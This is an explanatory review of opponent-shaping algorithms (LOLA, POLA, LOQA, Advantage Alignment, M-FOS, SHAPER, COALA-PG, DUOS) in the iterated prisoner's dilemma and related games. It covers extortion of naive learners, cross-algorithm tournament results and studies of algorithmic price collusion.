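The false assumption that the rival is a naive learner is therefore a flaw, but it does not prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This is probably because each player reciprocates more in order to influence the supposedly naive rival, and once both reciprocate enough, even a naive learner gains by cooperating. In the tandem game, the same assumption makes both players push harder.

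The learning rate that a player attributes to its rival seems to matter more. When Willi and colleagues set it to 0.03, every algorithm they tested in the prisoner's dilemma learned to defect. A player that correctly judges its rival to be a slow learner may thus defect because a single update promises too little. (M-FOS and related methods train over many of the rival's updates instead of looking one step ahead.)

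### The same policy in a different program

LOLA has another weakness, which affects any player that has to estimate its rival's parameters. Two programs can behave identically but learn differently, and nobody can tell them apart by watching the rival play. Suppose a rival cooperates 90% of the time, has a learning rate of 0.1 and would gain 1 point per unit of extra cooperation. If its program stores the probability itself, the next update raises it by 10 percentage points. If the program stores the logarithm of the odds, as many do, the update raises the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

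Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that the way a policy is represented can decide what LOLA learns. LOLA reliably found tit-for-tat when the policy was a simple table of probabilities. It never did when they transformed the table mathematically, even though the new version could still represent every policy. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in constant defection.

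The POLA algorithm measures updates by how much they change behaviour. A player looks for the policy that maximises its reward after the rival responds, minus a penalty for departing from its current behaviour. It assumes that the rival's response is subject to the same kind of penalty. In theory, two policies that behave alike then lead to the same update, even if their programs represent them differently. Finding the exact optimum is usually impractical, so the working versions approximate it with many small steps.

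Zhao and colleagues tested POLA in a prisoner's dilemma where the networks could use the whole history of play. Pairs of POLA learners cooperated nearly all the time and defected against a rival that always defected, while LOLA learners often defected against each other. When POLA had to model the rival from its actions, it did about as well in this game and only slightly worse in Coins. Having to model the rival therefore hurts performance much less once the form of the model no longer matters. But POLA still needs both players' payoffs, a way to simulate the game and many simulated matches for each update.

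### Shaping what the rival finds worthwhile

A player can avoid predicting parameters altogether if it predicts choices. In Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, the player assumes that its rival estimates the long-run value of each action and prefers the better one. If *Q*(C) and *Q*(D) are those values, the rival cooperates with probability

e^*Q*(C) / (e^*Q*(C) + e^*Q*(D)).

The player then changes its own policy so as to alter these values. The policy with probabilities *a* and *b* shows how. Cooperating now costs a memoryless rival 1 + *x* points on average, but makes the player more likely to cooperate in the next round. With a discount factor *d*, the difference between the rival's two values is

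*Q*(C) − *Q*(D) = *d*(*a* − *b*)(4 − *q*) − (1 + *x*).

This is the condition for LOLA again, with later payoffs discounted. Suppose *d* is 0.9 and the rival has been cooperating half the time. If the player acts at random, the difference is −1.5 and the formula predicts the rival will cooperate 18% of the time. If the player switches to tit-for-tat, the difference becomes 1.65 and the prediction rises to 84%.

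LOQA trains against copies of itself and, in Coins, against a store of up to 10,000 earlier versions. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned a policy close to tit-for-tat. With too much training, the copies cooperated so consistently that they rarely met a defection, and they became less likely to retaliate.

In a small version of Coins with nine squares, two LOQA players averaged 0.30 points per step, compared with 0.35 for two players that always cooperated. A player that always defected could hardly exploit LOQA players. LOQA's main advantage is speed. On grids of up to 36 squares, all its runs met a demanding standard for both cooperation and self-protection, while POLA and M-FOS met it only on the smallest grid.

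LOQA needs the rival's actions and payoffs, and the published version also uses the rival's estimates of its action values. A player using LOQA can replace those estimates with its own. LOQA cannot shape a rival that does not choose actions by their estimated values, such as one that follows a fixed rule.

### Returning good results

The same group then reduced the method to a single formula. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, use the advantage of a move, which is how much better it turns out than the average for that situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the player's own advantage in round *t*, *A*₁(*t*), with

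*A*₁(*t*) + β*d* × (discounted sum of the player's past advantages) × *A*₂(*t*),

where *A*₂(*t*) is the rival's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. If the player has done better than expected so far, it favours moves that help its rival. If it has done worse, the extra term pushes against the rival's interests, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

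For example, suppose that two players have chosen at random in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, where random play averages 2.25 points. On average, cooperating in the second round has an advantage of −0.75 for the player and 1.75 for the rival. With β at 1 and *d* at 0.9, the formula gives:

| First round | Player's advantage in that round | Adjusted advantage of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
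| Both cooperated | +0.75 | +0.31 |
| Only the rival cooperated | +2.75 | +3.15 |
| Only the player cooperated | −2.25 | −3.94 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −2.52 |

The player learns tit-for-tat, cooperating after the rival cooperated and defecting after the rival defected. The formula does not include the rival's last action, but it works here because the player can tell from its own results whether the rival cooperated. The players in Duque and colleagues' experiments also learned policies close to tit-for-tat.

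Duque and colleagues proved that LOQA contains the same kind of product of advantages, as does LOLA under certain conditions on how the policies are stored. They also proved that this extra term is zero when both players are at a Nash equilibrium. The term therefore will not drive players away from a good equilibrium, but it also will not move them out of constant mutual defection, which is another equilibrium.

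Unlike LOQA, the method can handle continuous actions. Duque and colleagues used a negotiation game in which two players bid between 0 and 5 for items that one values at 5 and the other at 1. Each player receives a share of an item in proportion to its bid. Suppose there are two items, and each player values a different one at 5. If both players bid 5 for both items, each earns 3. If each bids 5 for the item it values more and 1 for the other, each earns 4.33. If only one player cooperates in this way and the other bids 5 for both items, the cooperator earns 2.67 and the other earns 4.67, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

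Ordinary learners bid high for everything, and learners trained on the sum of both payoffs let others exploit them. Advantage Alignment cooperated with copies of itself and protected itself against players that always bid high. But the researchers had to make both players' valuations public to keep the comparison fair, because their method uses the rival's payoffs. The formula gains a term for each additional rival, according to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), so it needs every rival's advantages.

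### What the repairs leave in place

The later algorithms need less access to the rival's program, but all of them still need its payoffs:

| Algorithm | What the player uses besides the rival's payoffs | How it expects the rival to behave |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS | The rival's parameters (LOLA can estimate them from actions) | Makes one naive update |
| COLA | The rival's parameters and slopes | Uses the matching update rule |
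| POLA | The rival's parameters, or a model fitted to its actions | Improves its own payoff in small steps |
| LOQA | The rival's actions and action values, which it can estimate | Prefers actions with higher values |
| Advantage Alignment | The rival's actions and its own estimates of the rival's advantages | Prefers actions with higher values and keeps learning |

The results for LOQA and Advantage Alignment come from their own designers. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce those results for a 2026 tournament, neither algorithm passed their checks, so they left both out.

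These algorithms also need many matches to learn. Most of the experiments above used discount factors between 0.9 and 0.96, high enough for retaliation to matter. But the learners keep their policies fixed during a match and update them between matches, using thousands of matches for each update. LOQA took only about 15 minutes to train in the prisoner's dilemma on one processor, but its 4,500 updates used 2,048 matches each, for a total of more than nine million 50-round matches.

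## Can a learner influence its rival using only its own experience?

The shaping algorithms described so far need a rival's payoffs to calculate how the rival will change. A player could instead discover by trial and error which of its policies make a learning rival more cooperative. To do this, it has to play a long series of matches against a rival that updates its policy between matches, and judge its behaviour by its total payoff over the series.

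Suppose a series has 20 matches and the rival starts by choosing at random. In the first match, a player that always defects averages 3 points a round, while a player using tit-for-tat averages about 2.25. A learner that treats each match as a separate task will therefore prefer to defect. But if the rival has found its best reply by the second match, it defects against the defector, who then averages 1 point a round, and cooperates with the tit-for-tat player, who then averages 3. Over the series, the defector averages 1.1 points a round and the tit-for-tat player 2.96.

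M-FOS, from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), applies ordinary trial-and-error learning to the whole series of matches by treating each match as one step in a larger game. The state is both players' current policies, the move is M-FOS's policy for the next match, and the reward is M-FOS's payoff in that match. A memory-one policy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS is therefore a small neural network that takes in ten probabilities, five from each player, and outputs the five it will use next.

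In this version, M-FOS reads the rival's whole policy after every match, though it does not need the rival's payoffs or learning rule. It also needs a lot of training. According to Lee and colleagues, the original program trains on 1,024 batches of 4,096 series, with 100 matches in each series.

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments, so adding 3 again makes mutual cooperation worth 2 points and mutual defection 1. On this scale, M-FOS averaged 2.49 points against a naive learner, which averaged 0.86. M-FOS played something like tit-for-tat until the rival cooperated, then alternated between a harsher policy and defection. The naive learner changed its policy too slowly to keep up, so it earned less than it would have by always defecting. Lee and colleagues closely reproduced these scores.

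### Extortion

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a rival that sees each new policy in advance and plays close to the best reply. M-FOS could no longer profit from the rival's slowness, but it still got the larger share. It had learned something close to extortion, a kind of policy that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such policy is:

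| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 7/9 |
| Only the rival cooperated | 2/3 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 |

In a long match, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by exactly twice as much as the rival's does, whatever the rival does. If the rival always defects, both players get 1 point a round. If the rival always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.5 points and the rival 2.25. The rival therefore does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner gets most of the benefit. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, report that the researchers had not expected M-FOS to find a strategy that people had discovered only about a decade earlier.

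M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring 2.27 points to LOLA's 0.91, but this result is less reliable. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two methods and reported the better result for each rival. With the other method, M-FOS averaged 1.97 and LOLA 1.98, which is almost full cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents that train together from the start face the same difficulty as any two independent learners. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. Both agents learned policies close to tit-for-tat and averaged 1.99 points. The policy M-FOS learns thus depends on its training partners. According to the summary in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners, while two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

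### Replacing the rival's policy with a memory

In Coins, the policy is a neural network with too many parameters to read in this way, so Lu and colleagues built a version of M-FOS that reads a record of the previous match instead. Lee and colleagues note that this record includes both players' rewards.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) derives SHAPER from M-FOS. SHAPER needs neither the rival's policy nor its rewards. It is a single recurrent network, which has a memory that changes after every round. Other recurrent agents usually clear their memory after each match, but SHAPER keeps it until the series of matches ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, the network chooses its next action after seeing what both players did. It can react to the rival's last move, as tit-for-tat does, and also to changes in the rival's behaviour over many matches.

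The network's parameters stay fixed during a series, so everything it learns about a particular rival has to go into its memory. To train it, Khan and colleagues tried many slightly altered copies of the network and moved its parameters towards those of the copies with the highest total payoffs. (*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) later tested opponent shaping with language models.)

Against naive learners, SHAPER averaged 2.9 points on the same scale as before, and its rival averaged 0.2. M-FOS got 2.4 and its rival 0.7. A simpler agent, which used the same policy throughout the series and remembered only one round, got 2.0 and its rival 1.7. In these experiments, more memory mainly let an agent take more from its rival.

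Khan and colleagues also checked whether SHAPER was following the rival's learning. They had the naive learner stop updating its policy after two matches, which had never happened during SHAPER's training. Once a rival has stopped learning, there is no point in rewarding its cooperation. SHAPER began to defect, whether the rival's final policy was cooperative or not, and averaged 2.2 points. A version without memory between matches did not change its behaviour and averaged 1.75 points.

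But a rival can earn a low payoff even when an agent has not shaped its learning. In Coins, trained agents sometimes picked up every coin before a new rival could reach one, so the rival had nothing to learn from. Khan and colleagues found that rivals learned better when they saw the board from their own position. They recommend checking that a rival can learn against a skilled agent that does no shaping.

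### Counting the effect on every match

Because a single match is too noisy, learners usually play a batch of matches in parallel and update their policies once, using all the results. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, showed that an agent can easily misjudge its influence on a rival that learns this way.

Suppose the batch has 16 parallel matches. If the player cooperates in one round of one match, it loses 2 points but slightly shifts the rival's next update. That shift gains the player half a point per match in later play, and since the rival uses its new policy in all 16 matches, the later gains total 8 points. A learner that counts only the match in which it cooperated records a loss of 2 points and a gain of half a point, so it learns to defect. M-FOS's learning rule has much the same flaw, because it averages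 the later gain over the 16 matches but counts the immediate loss in full.

Meulemans and colleagues' algorithm, COALA-PG, averages both the loss and the gain over the 16 matches. The loss becomes 0.125 points and the gain remains 0.5, so the agent learns to cooperate in that round. Like SHAPER, a COALA-PG agent has one network whose memory lasts for the whole series, and it reads both players' actions but not the rival's policy, payoffs or learning rule. It learns by following an estimate of the slope of its payoff, whereas SHAPER tries out altered copies.

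In the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues ran series of 20 matches of 10 rounds each. Their agents first encouraged naive learners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the series. When the researchers trained the same network with M-FOS's rule, it defected from the beginning and earned less. M-FOS had done well in its original experiments, but in those it could set its policy directly and received exact payoffs instead of noisy samples.

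### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain in three steps why agents that learn to exploit naive learners still cooperate with one another. They tested each step with memory-one policies and exact payoffs.

First, an agent benefits from extorting a naive learner. If an agent that always defects starts to cooperate occasionally after its rival has cooperated, the rival gains by cooperating more and soon learns to do so. The agent loses a little by cooperating but gains much more from the rival's cooperation. It has no reason to offer an equal split, because the naive learner accepts any terms that make cooperation more rewarding than defection. In the simulations, agents that began by always defecting escaped mutual defection this way and went on to learn extortion.

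In the second step, two extortioners meet. If both use the policy in the table above, each player's payoff must exceed 1 by twice as much as the other's. This is possible only if both get exactly 1, so neither gains from extortion. But a player that switched to constant cooperation against this rival would earn 2.25 points. Both players therefore learn to cooperate more, and in the simulations extortion turned into mutual cooperation.

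The third step is to explain where the extortion comes from. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents of this kind could not escape mutual defection when trained only against one another. Each agent's parameters change only after a series has ended, so its rival has no learning to influence during the series. An agent that always defects then gets no evidence that rewarding cooperation would benefit it. Naive learners provide that evidence because they update after every match. In a mixed population, training against naive learners moves the agents from constant defection towards extortion, and training against one another moves them from extortion to cooperation. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium.

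Strict tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in the mixed population either, because an agent can shape naive learners faster by departing from it slightly. The resulting agents still cooperated fully with one another. They also kept extorting naive learners, who therefore lose reward while teaching the rest of the population to cooperate.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks. They trained four COALA-PG agents whose partners were naive learners three-quarters of the time, without telling them which kind of partner they faced. The agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, but cooperation failed without the naive learners. The account also fits LOLA, which cooperates with a copy of itself when it looks a few updates ahead but tries to extort the copy when it looks 20 ahead.

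The evidence for the third step is weaker than for the first. Meulemans and colleagues did not release their code, so Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from its description. Their version learned to exploit naive learners even faster than the original, but it did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups. M-FOS offers some independent support, since its agents also learned to cooperate when they trained first with naive partners and then gradually with each other.

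### Why it can help not to know the partner

Naive learners may be unnecessary if agents can adapt to a partner during a single match. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on COALA-PG, tested this with sequence models in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. These networks read the whole record of a match so far before choosing the next action. Each agent played half of its 100-round matches against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one policy, whose five probabilities could each be anything from 0 to 1. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

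The researchers used two training methods. The first, a standard method called A2C, makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. In the second, the network learns to predict how a match will continue, simulates 15 rounds after each possible action, and favours the action with the better result. Its training started with 200,000 recorded matches between random policies. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 runs.

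Weis and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

| Training partners | What the agent knew about its partner | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Half learning agents, half random policies | Only what it saw during the match | Cooperation |
| Learning agents only | Only what it saw during the match | Mutual defection |
| Half learning agents, half random policies | A random policy's probabilities, or that the partner was a learning agent | Mutual defection |

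The last row is surprising because an agent can always ignore information it does not want. But the information changes what the agent has to learn, which in turn changes how others learn to treat it.

An agent that does not know its partner must learn during the match how that partner behaves. It should defect against a policy that cooperates half the time whatever happens, but cooperate with one that resembles tit-for-tat. It can tell them apart only by trying some actions and seeing how the partner responds. A partner can influence an agent that has learned to do this by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. The agent will soon cooperate, much as a naive learner would, but within a single match.

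An agent that knows from the start that its partner is another learning agent can use a separate policy for such partners, without needing to test or adapt to them. If that policy always defects, the partner gains nothing by rewarding cooperation and does best to defect too. An agent that doesn't know what kind of partner it has can't separate its policies this way, because it has to use the same adaptable behaviour with everyone. Without the random policies, an agent never needs to learn adaptable behaviour.

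Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against random policies, and it learned to find the best reply to each partner during the match. They then fixed that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they paired two such extortioners. Each made the other more cooperative during a match, and further training made both more cooperative from one match to the next.

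This last stage was less reliable with A2C. The pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to mutual defection. In the comparison without random policies, the researchers also had to replace the predictive method's starting data with random sequences of actions, which could also have affected the result. A2C used no such data and still ended in defection, so the absence of random policies is the more likely cause.

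The cooperation depends on some of the random policies reciprocating. If every fixed partner always defected, the best reply would never depend on the partner's behaviour, and an agent would have no reason to become adaptable. A designer therefore needs to provide a varied set of policies that includes some that reciprocate, but does not need a model of how any particular rival learns.

### Learning the update rule itself

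All of these agents store what they learn about a rival in a network's memory, where it is hard to inspect. DUOS, the algorithm by Lee and colleagues, keeps the policy and the rule that updates it in separate networks. The policy starts at random in every series. The researchers trained the update rule beforehand, and it stays fixed during play.

After each match of 20 rounds, the rule receives the following information about each of the five situations that a memory-one policy distinguishes:

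- the share of rounds that the player spent in that situation
- how often the rival cooperated there
- the player's current probability of cooperating there
- the player's average payoff there

It also receives the player's own payoff table and average payoff for the match, and keeps a memory of earlier matches. To estimate how often the rival cooperates, it adds one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to the record. If the rival cooperated in three of four rounds, the estimate is 4/6, or 67%. The estimate is 50% for a situation that never came up.

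The rule then changes the player's probability of cooperating in each situation. It can change the logarithm of the odds by at most 1 per match, so a probability of 50% can rise to at most 73% after one match, 88% after two and 95% after three. This limit prevents a single unusual match from changing the policy drastically.

DUOS does not need anyone to label an action as cooperative. Lee and colleagues run every update twice, the second time with the names of the two actions swapped, and average the results, so calling defection "cooperation" would make no difference. DUOS can still compute from the payoff table which of the rival's actions is better for the player.

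Lee and colleagues trained the rule in simulation:

1. They chose a partner for the player. At first, 40% of the weight went to copies of DUOS, 40% to naive learners, and 10% each to players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.
2. They ran four series of 100 matches from the same starting policies, adding small random changes to each of the rule's updates.
3. They compared each series with the average of the other three. If it had gone better, they adjusted the rule to make its random changes more likely, and if it had gone worse, less likely.
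4. After 800 rounds of this training, they trained a new opponent to exploit the current rule, added it to the partners and continued training. They did this six times, and also added fixed policies such as tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift.

This method only compares the results of different series. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't have to calculate how the rival's update depends on the player's policy.

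DUOS learned to cooperate with copies of itself, including copies from separate training runs, but its training directly favoured this. When DUOS plays itself in training, Lee and colleagues credit both copies with the average of their two payoffs. If one copy exploits the other in a round, that average is 2.5 points, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Both copies also use the same rule, so any change that makes one more exploitative does the same to the other.

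DUOS had no such incentive to cooperate with naive learners. In series of 50 matches, both players at first cooperated in about half of the rounds, but by the end the naive learner cooperated in 93% and DUOS in only 16%. This naive learner also changed its policy faster than any that DUOS had faced in training, so DUOS had not simply adapted to one familiar learning rate.

Lee and colleagues then checked whether the naive learner was responding to DUOS's final policy or to the way that policy had developed. They repeated the series with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, and the naive learner ended up cooperating in just 14% of rounds. DUOS had therefore obtained the cooperation by changing its policy over time, first making cooperation rewarding and later taking advantage of it. This is strong evidence of shaping, even though DUOS was not explicitly trained to shape its rival.

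In matching pennies, the extra training against exploiters cut what a newly trained opponent could gain from DUOS by more than half. The improvement in the prisoner's dilemma was so small that it could have been due to chance.

### What the agents still see

None of these agents needs the rival's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, and only M-FOS reads the rival's policy. The others still see the rival's actions:

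| Agent | What it reads during play | Length of play in training |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Both players' policies | 100 matches, with later rounds discounted by a factor of 0.96 |
| SHAPER | Both players' actions | 100 matches of 100 rounds |
| COALA-PG | Both players' actions | 20 matches of 10 rounds |
| Weis and colleagues' agents | Both players' actions, and in one version its own payoffs | One match of 100 rounds |
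| DUOS | Both players' actions, its own payoffs, payoff table and policy | 100 matches of 20 rounds |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, hiding the rival's actions might not matter much. SHAPER or a sequence model could take the player's own actions and payoffs as input, as R-lopars does, and would have exactly the same information as if it saw the rival's actions. If payoffs were noisy, the agent would have to infer the rival's behaviour, and gradual changes in it, from unreliable signals, which would be much harder.

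Coins only partly tests how the agents would cope without seeing their rivals' actions. They see the board instead of a list of actions, but Khan and colleagues found that the board often shows what a player has just done. For example, if both players and a coin are on the same square, they have probably just collected a coin there, which means that one of them took the other's. DUOS's version for Coins also tracks which coins each player picks up. Even with this information, its update rule was almost identical to ordinary learning and did not shape the rival.

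The length of play matters too, because an agent has to decide when to stop encouraging a rival to cooperate. COALA-PG agents exploited naive learners towards the end of a series, when the rival had little time left to respond. If the series continued for another 80 matches, the same behaviour would probably reduce the agent's reward, since the rival could learn to defect.

Lee and colleagues found direct evidence that such agents' performance depends on the length they trained for. A SHAPER agent trained on series of 100 matches, each with 100 rounds, averaged 3.63 points a round in series of that length, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In series of 50 matches with 20 rounds each, it averaged only 2.67. Agents trained for the shorter series averaged 2.97, so the unfamiliar length seems to account for about a third of the drop. Shorter series probably also leave less time to profit from a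 rival once it starts cooperating.

DUOS trained on series of 100 matches but coped with series of 50 against naive learners. The extra weight its training gave to early results may have helped. Unlike DUOS's memory-one policy, Weis and colleagues' agents read the whole record of a match, so they could in principle learn to defect only in the last round. The researchers used 100 rounds to approximate an endless match and considered that long enough for networks as small as theirs. A larger network might learn to recognise the last round, and cooperation could then begin to break down from the last round backwards.

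## How do these algorithms fare against partners they were not designed for?

A new partner may learn in an unfamiliar way and play for an unfamiliar length of time. Most of the results so far come from an algorithm's own designers, who usually tested it with copies of itself, naive learners or other partners it had met in training. Lee and colleagues ran a broader tournament in which nine learners played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fewer learners played Chicken, Stag Hunt, matching pennies and Coins.

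In the prisoner's dilemma, every pair of trained agents played 128 series of 50 matches of 20 rounds each. Agents kept what they had learned between matches but started afresh in each series. An entrant's score is its average payoff per round against the other entrants, each weighted equally, and excludes games against its own copies.

Most of the entrants are familiar. LOLA-OM and POLA-OM are versions of LOLA and POLA that estimate the rival's policy from its actions, and M-FOS-H is a version of M-FOS that sees the actions of the last match instead of the rival's policy. Reciprocator, the one newcomer, adds to its own payoff a reward tied to how the rival fares. The entrants had very different information about their rivals:

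| Entrant | Rival's actions | Rival's policy | Rival's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER, COALA-PG | Every round | No | No |
| DUOS, M-FOS-H | Last match | No | No |
| M-FOS, naive learner | No | Yes | No |
| LOLA-OM, POLA-OM | Last match | Estimated | Yes |
| Reciprocator | In practice matches | Yes | Yes |

Reciprocator also played 2,048 unscored practice matches before every update. No entrant received only its payoffs as feedback, so we cannot tell from the tournament how satisficing rules or R-lopars would have done against these opponents.

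### Who ran it and who was missing

Lee and colleagues were judging a contest that included their own algorithm, DUOS. As precautions, they wrote down what would count as a successful reproduction before running nearly all of their checks on the other algorithms, and they used the original designers' settings where they could.

Even so, some of the competing algorithms are their own reconstructions. They rebuilt COALA-PG from its description, adapted POLA to small games, and had no published result to check M-FOS-H against. SHAPER averaged 2.97 points in its check, below the 3.15 required, but they included it anyway. Reciprocator failed all eight test runs with the formula in its paper but passed all eight with its released code.

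The tournament excludes LOQA and Advantage Alignment because neither reliably reproduced its published policy. LOQA did so in one of three runs with the settings in its paper, and in none of three with the settings in its code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, possibly because of a missing detail, since its designers had not released the code or printed the payoffs for their prisoner's dilemma experiment. Both algorithms cooperated well in their designers' own experiments, so excluding them may have made the field less cooperative.

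DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma, but new algorithms tend to win the tournaments that their designers run. LOLA came first in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, and R-lopars had the best overall score in Crandall and colleagues' tournament. M-FOS came first in Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament but fourth in the one that DUOS won.

### High scores with little cooperation

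The table gives each entrant's score, its results against the naive learner, and its results with copies of itself. The self-play results are scaled from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best.

| Entrant | Score | Against the naive learner (own payoff, naive learner's payoff) | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96, 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LOLA-OM | 1.96 | 2.90, 2.60 | 0.43 |
| SHAPER | 1.94 | 3.53, 1.57 | 0.33 |
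| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88, 1.08 | 0.005 |
| POLA-OM | 1.79 | 3.75, 1.26 | 0.06 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.73 | 3.13, 1.83 | 0 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08, 1.93 | 0.62 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | 0.03 |
| COALA-PG | 1.54 | 2.02, 1.93 | 0.09 |

The nine scores average 1.81 points. Even the winner earned less than the 2.25 points that two players choosing by coin toss would have averaged against each other, so most of the algorithms spent much of their time defecting when paired with unfamiliar partners. A player choosing by coin toss would still have done badly in the tournament, because the others could have defected against it.

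Only three of the 36 pairings gave both players more than 2 points a round: LOLA-OM with the naive learner, with DUOS and with Reciprocator. When only one player defects, the pair gets 5 points in total, so a pair can average more than that only if both players sometimes cooperate in the same round. LOLA-OM and the naive learner together averaged 5.50 points a round, so they both cooperated in at least half of all rounds. LOLA-OM and DUOS averaged 5.34, so they did so in at least a third. But LOLA-OM got less than 1.4 points a round against POLA-OM, COALA-PG and M-FOS-H.

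DUOS earned its highest payoff by exploiting the naive learner. By the end of a series, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%, and DUOS received 4.39 points a round. If we exclude all games against the naive learner, DUOS still comes first with an average of 1.93, but its lead over LOLA-OM falls from 0.22 points to 0.10.

Like tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments, DUOS won overall without beating most of its rivals. It outscored only the naive learner and Reciprocator, and lost narrowly to the other six. It did well because it scored more in the matches it lost than its rivals scored against each other. For example, M-FOS and SHAPER averaged 1.42 and 1.35 when they met, while DUOS got 1.73 against M-FOS and 1.93 against SHAPER.

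COALA-PG may have come last more because of the length of play than because of its unfamiliar partners. Its agents had learned to exploit naive learners towards the end of a 20-match series, but here the series continued for another 30 matches.

### What exploiters do to each other

M-FOS and SHAPER trained only with naive learners, separately for each game, and how this affected their play against each other depended on the game. In Stag Hunt, where nobody can gain by defecting against a cooperator, they averaged 3.97 points each out of a possible 4. A learner that steers a naive partner in this game does best by steering it towards mutual cooperation.

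Chicken has the opposite effect. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if they crash, they get nothing. Against a naive learner, a driver scores more by going straight until the learner gives way. When M-FOS met SHAPER, neither gave way, and they averaged 0.06 and 0.26 points.

Lu and colleagues had seen the same thing with LOLA in a harsher version of Chicken, where each player loses 100 points in a crash. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, close to the maximum of 1, but −85.96 against a copy of itself, which means the two crashed about 86% of the time.

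### Cooperation depends on the training partners

DUOS behaved very differently with copies of itself than with most unfamiliar partners. When two copies played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a whole series and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from separate training runs cooperated at similar rates.

DUOS had trained partly with copies of itself, under a scoring rule that favoured cooperation between them, while the M-FOS entrant had never trained with a copy. Their self-play scores therefore don't show that DUOS is a cooperative algorithm and M-FOS a selfish one. M-FOS and its variant M-FOS-H averaged 1.05 and 1.04 points against each other, so both must have defected in about 97% of rounds or more.

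Lee and colleagues then trained M-FOS on Lu and colleagues' schedule, which gradually replaces naive learners with a second M-FOS agent. After about two-thirds of the training, the two agents met only each other. They ended up averaging 2.988 points out of a possible 3, or 1.03 on the self-play scale, slightly above DUOS. Changing the training partners without changing the algorithm was enough to turn almost constant defection into almost constant cooperation.

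These two M-FOS agents had trained together, though, so we can't infer from their score whether either would cooperate with an M-FOS agent from another training run.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar dependence in an algorithm called BRS. A BRS agent trains against a "detective", an opponent that works out the best reply to the agent's current policy. The agent adjusts its policy so that the detective's reply is better for the agent. It also trains against a copy of itself.

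In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, BRS agents learned tit-for-tat. Without training against copies of themselves, they learned to defect in the first round and copy the rival afterwards. The opening defection earns an agent two more points against a rational rival that knows the agent's strategy. Against tit-for-tat, such a rival cooperates for five rounds and defects in the last, which gives the agent 15 points. If the agent defects first, the rival's best reply is the same, and the agent gets 17. But two agents that both defect first copy each other's defections to the end and get 6 points each, while two tit-for-tat players get 18.

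Weis and colleagues' experiments suggest the same thing, since their agents cooperated or defected depending on whether their training partners included random policies. A claim that an algorithm "learns to cooperate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the partners the algorithm trained with.

### Copies that trained apart

If two firms buy the same pricing software and train it separately, their programs will compete without having trained together. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with Q-learners that set prices and could see both sellers' last prices. They measured cooperation with an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at the highest possible joint profits. Sellers that had trained together for an average of more than two million rounds scored between 0.70 and 0.87.

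The researchers then paired sellers from different training runs that had identical settings and differed only in their random numbers. With their policies fixed, the sellers fell back to roughly competitive profits and stayed there however long they played.

This happened because each pair had learned its own way of punishing a price cut and returning to high prices. Two pairs could charge the same prices and still respond differently to a disturbance. A seller from one pair therefore reacted wrongly to the responses of a seller from another.

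When the sellers could keep learning, they recovered a fairly high level of cooperation, but this took more rounds than most real firms could wait. A simpler remedy was to let each seller see only its own last price. These sellers learned simpler patterns, which for some levels of cost also let them cooperate with unfamiliar partners. However, a seller with a fixed policy of this kind cannot respond when its rival undercuts it.

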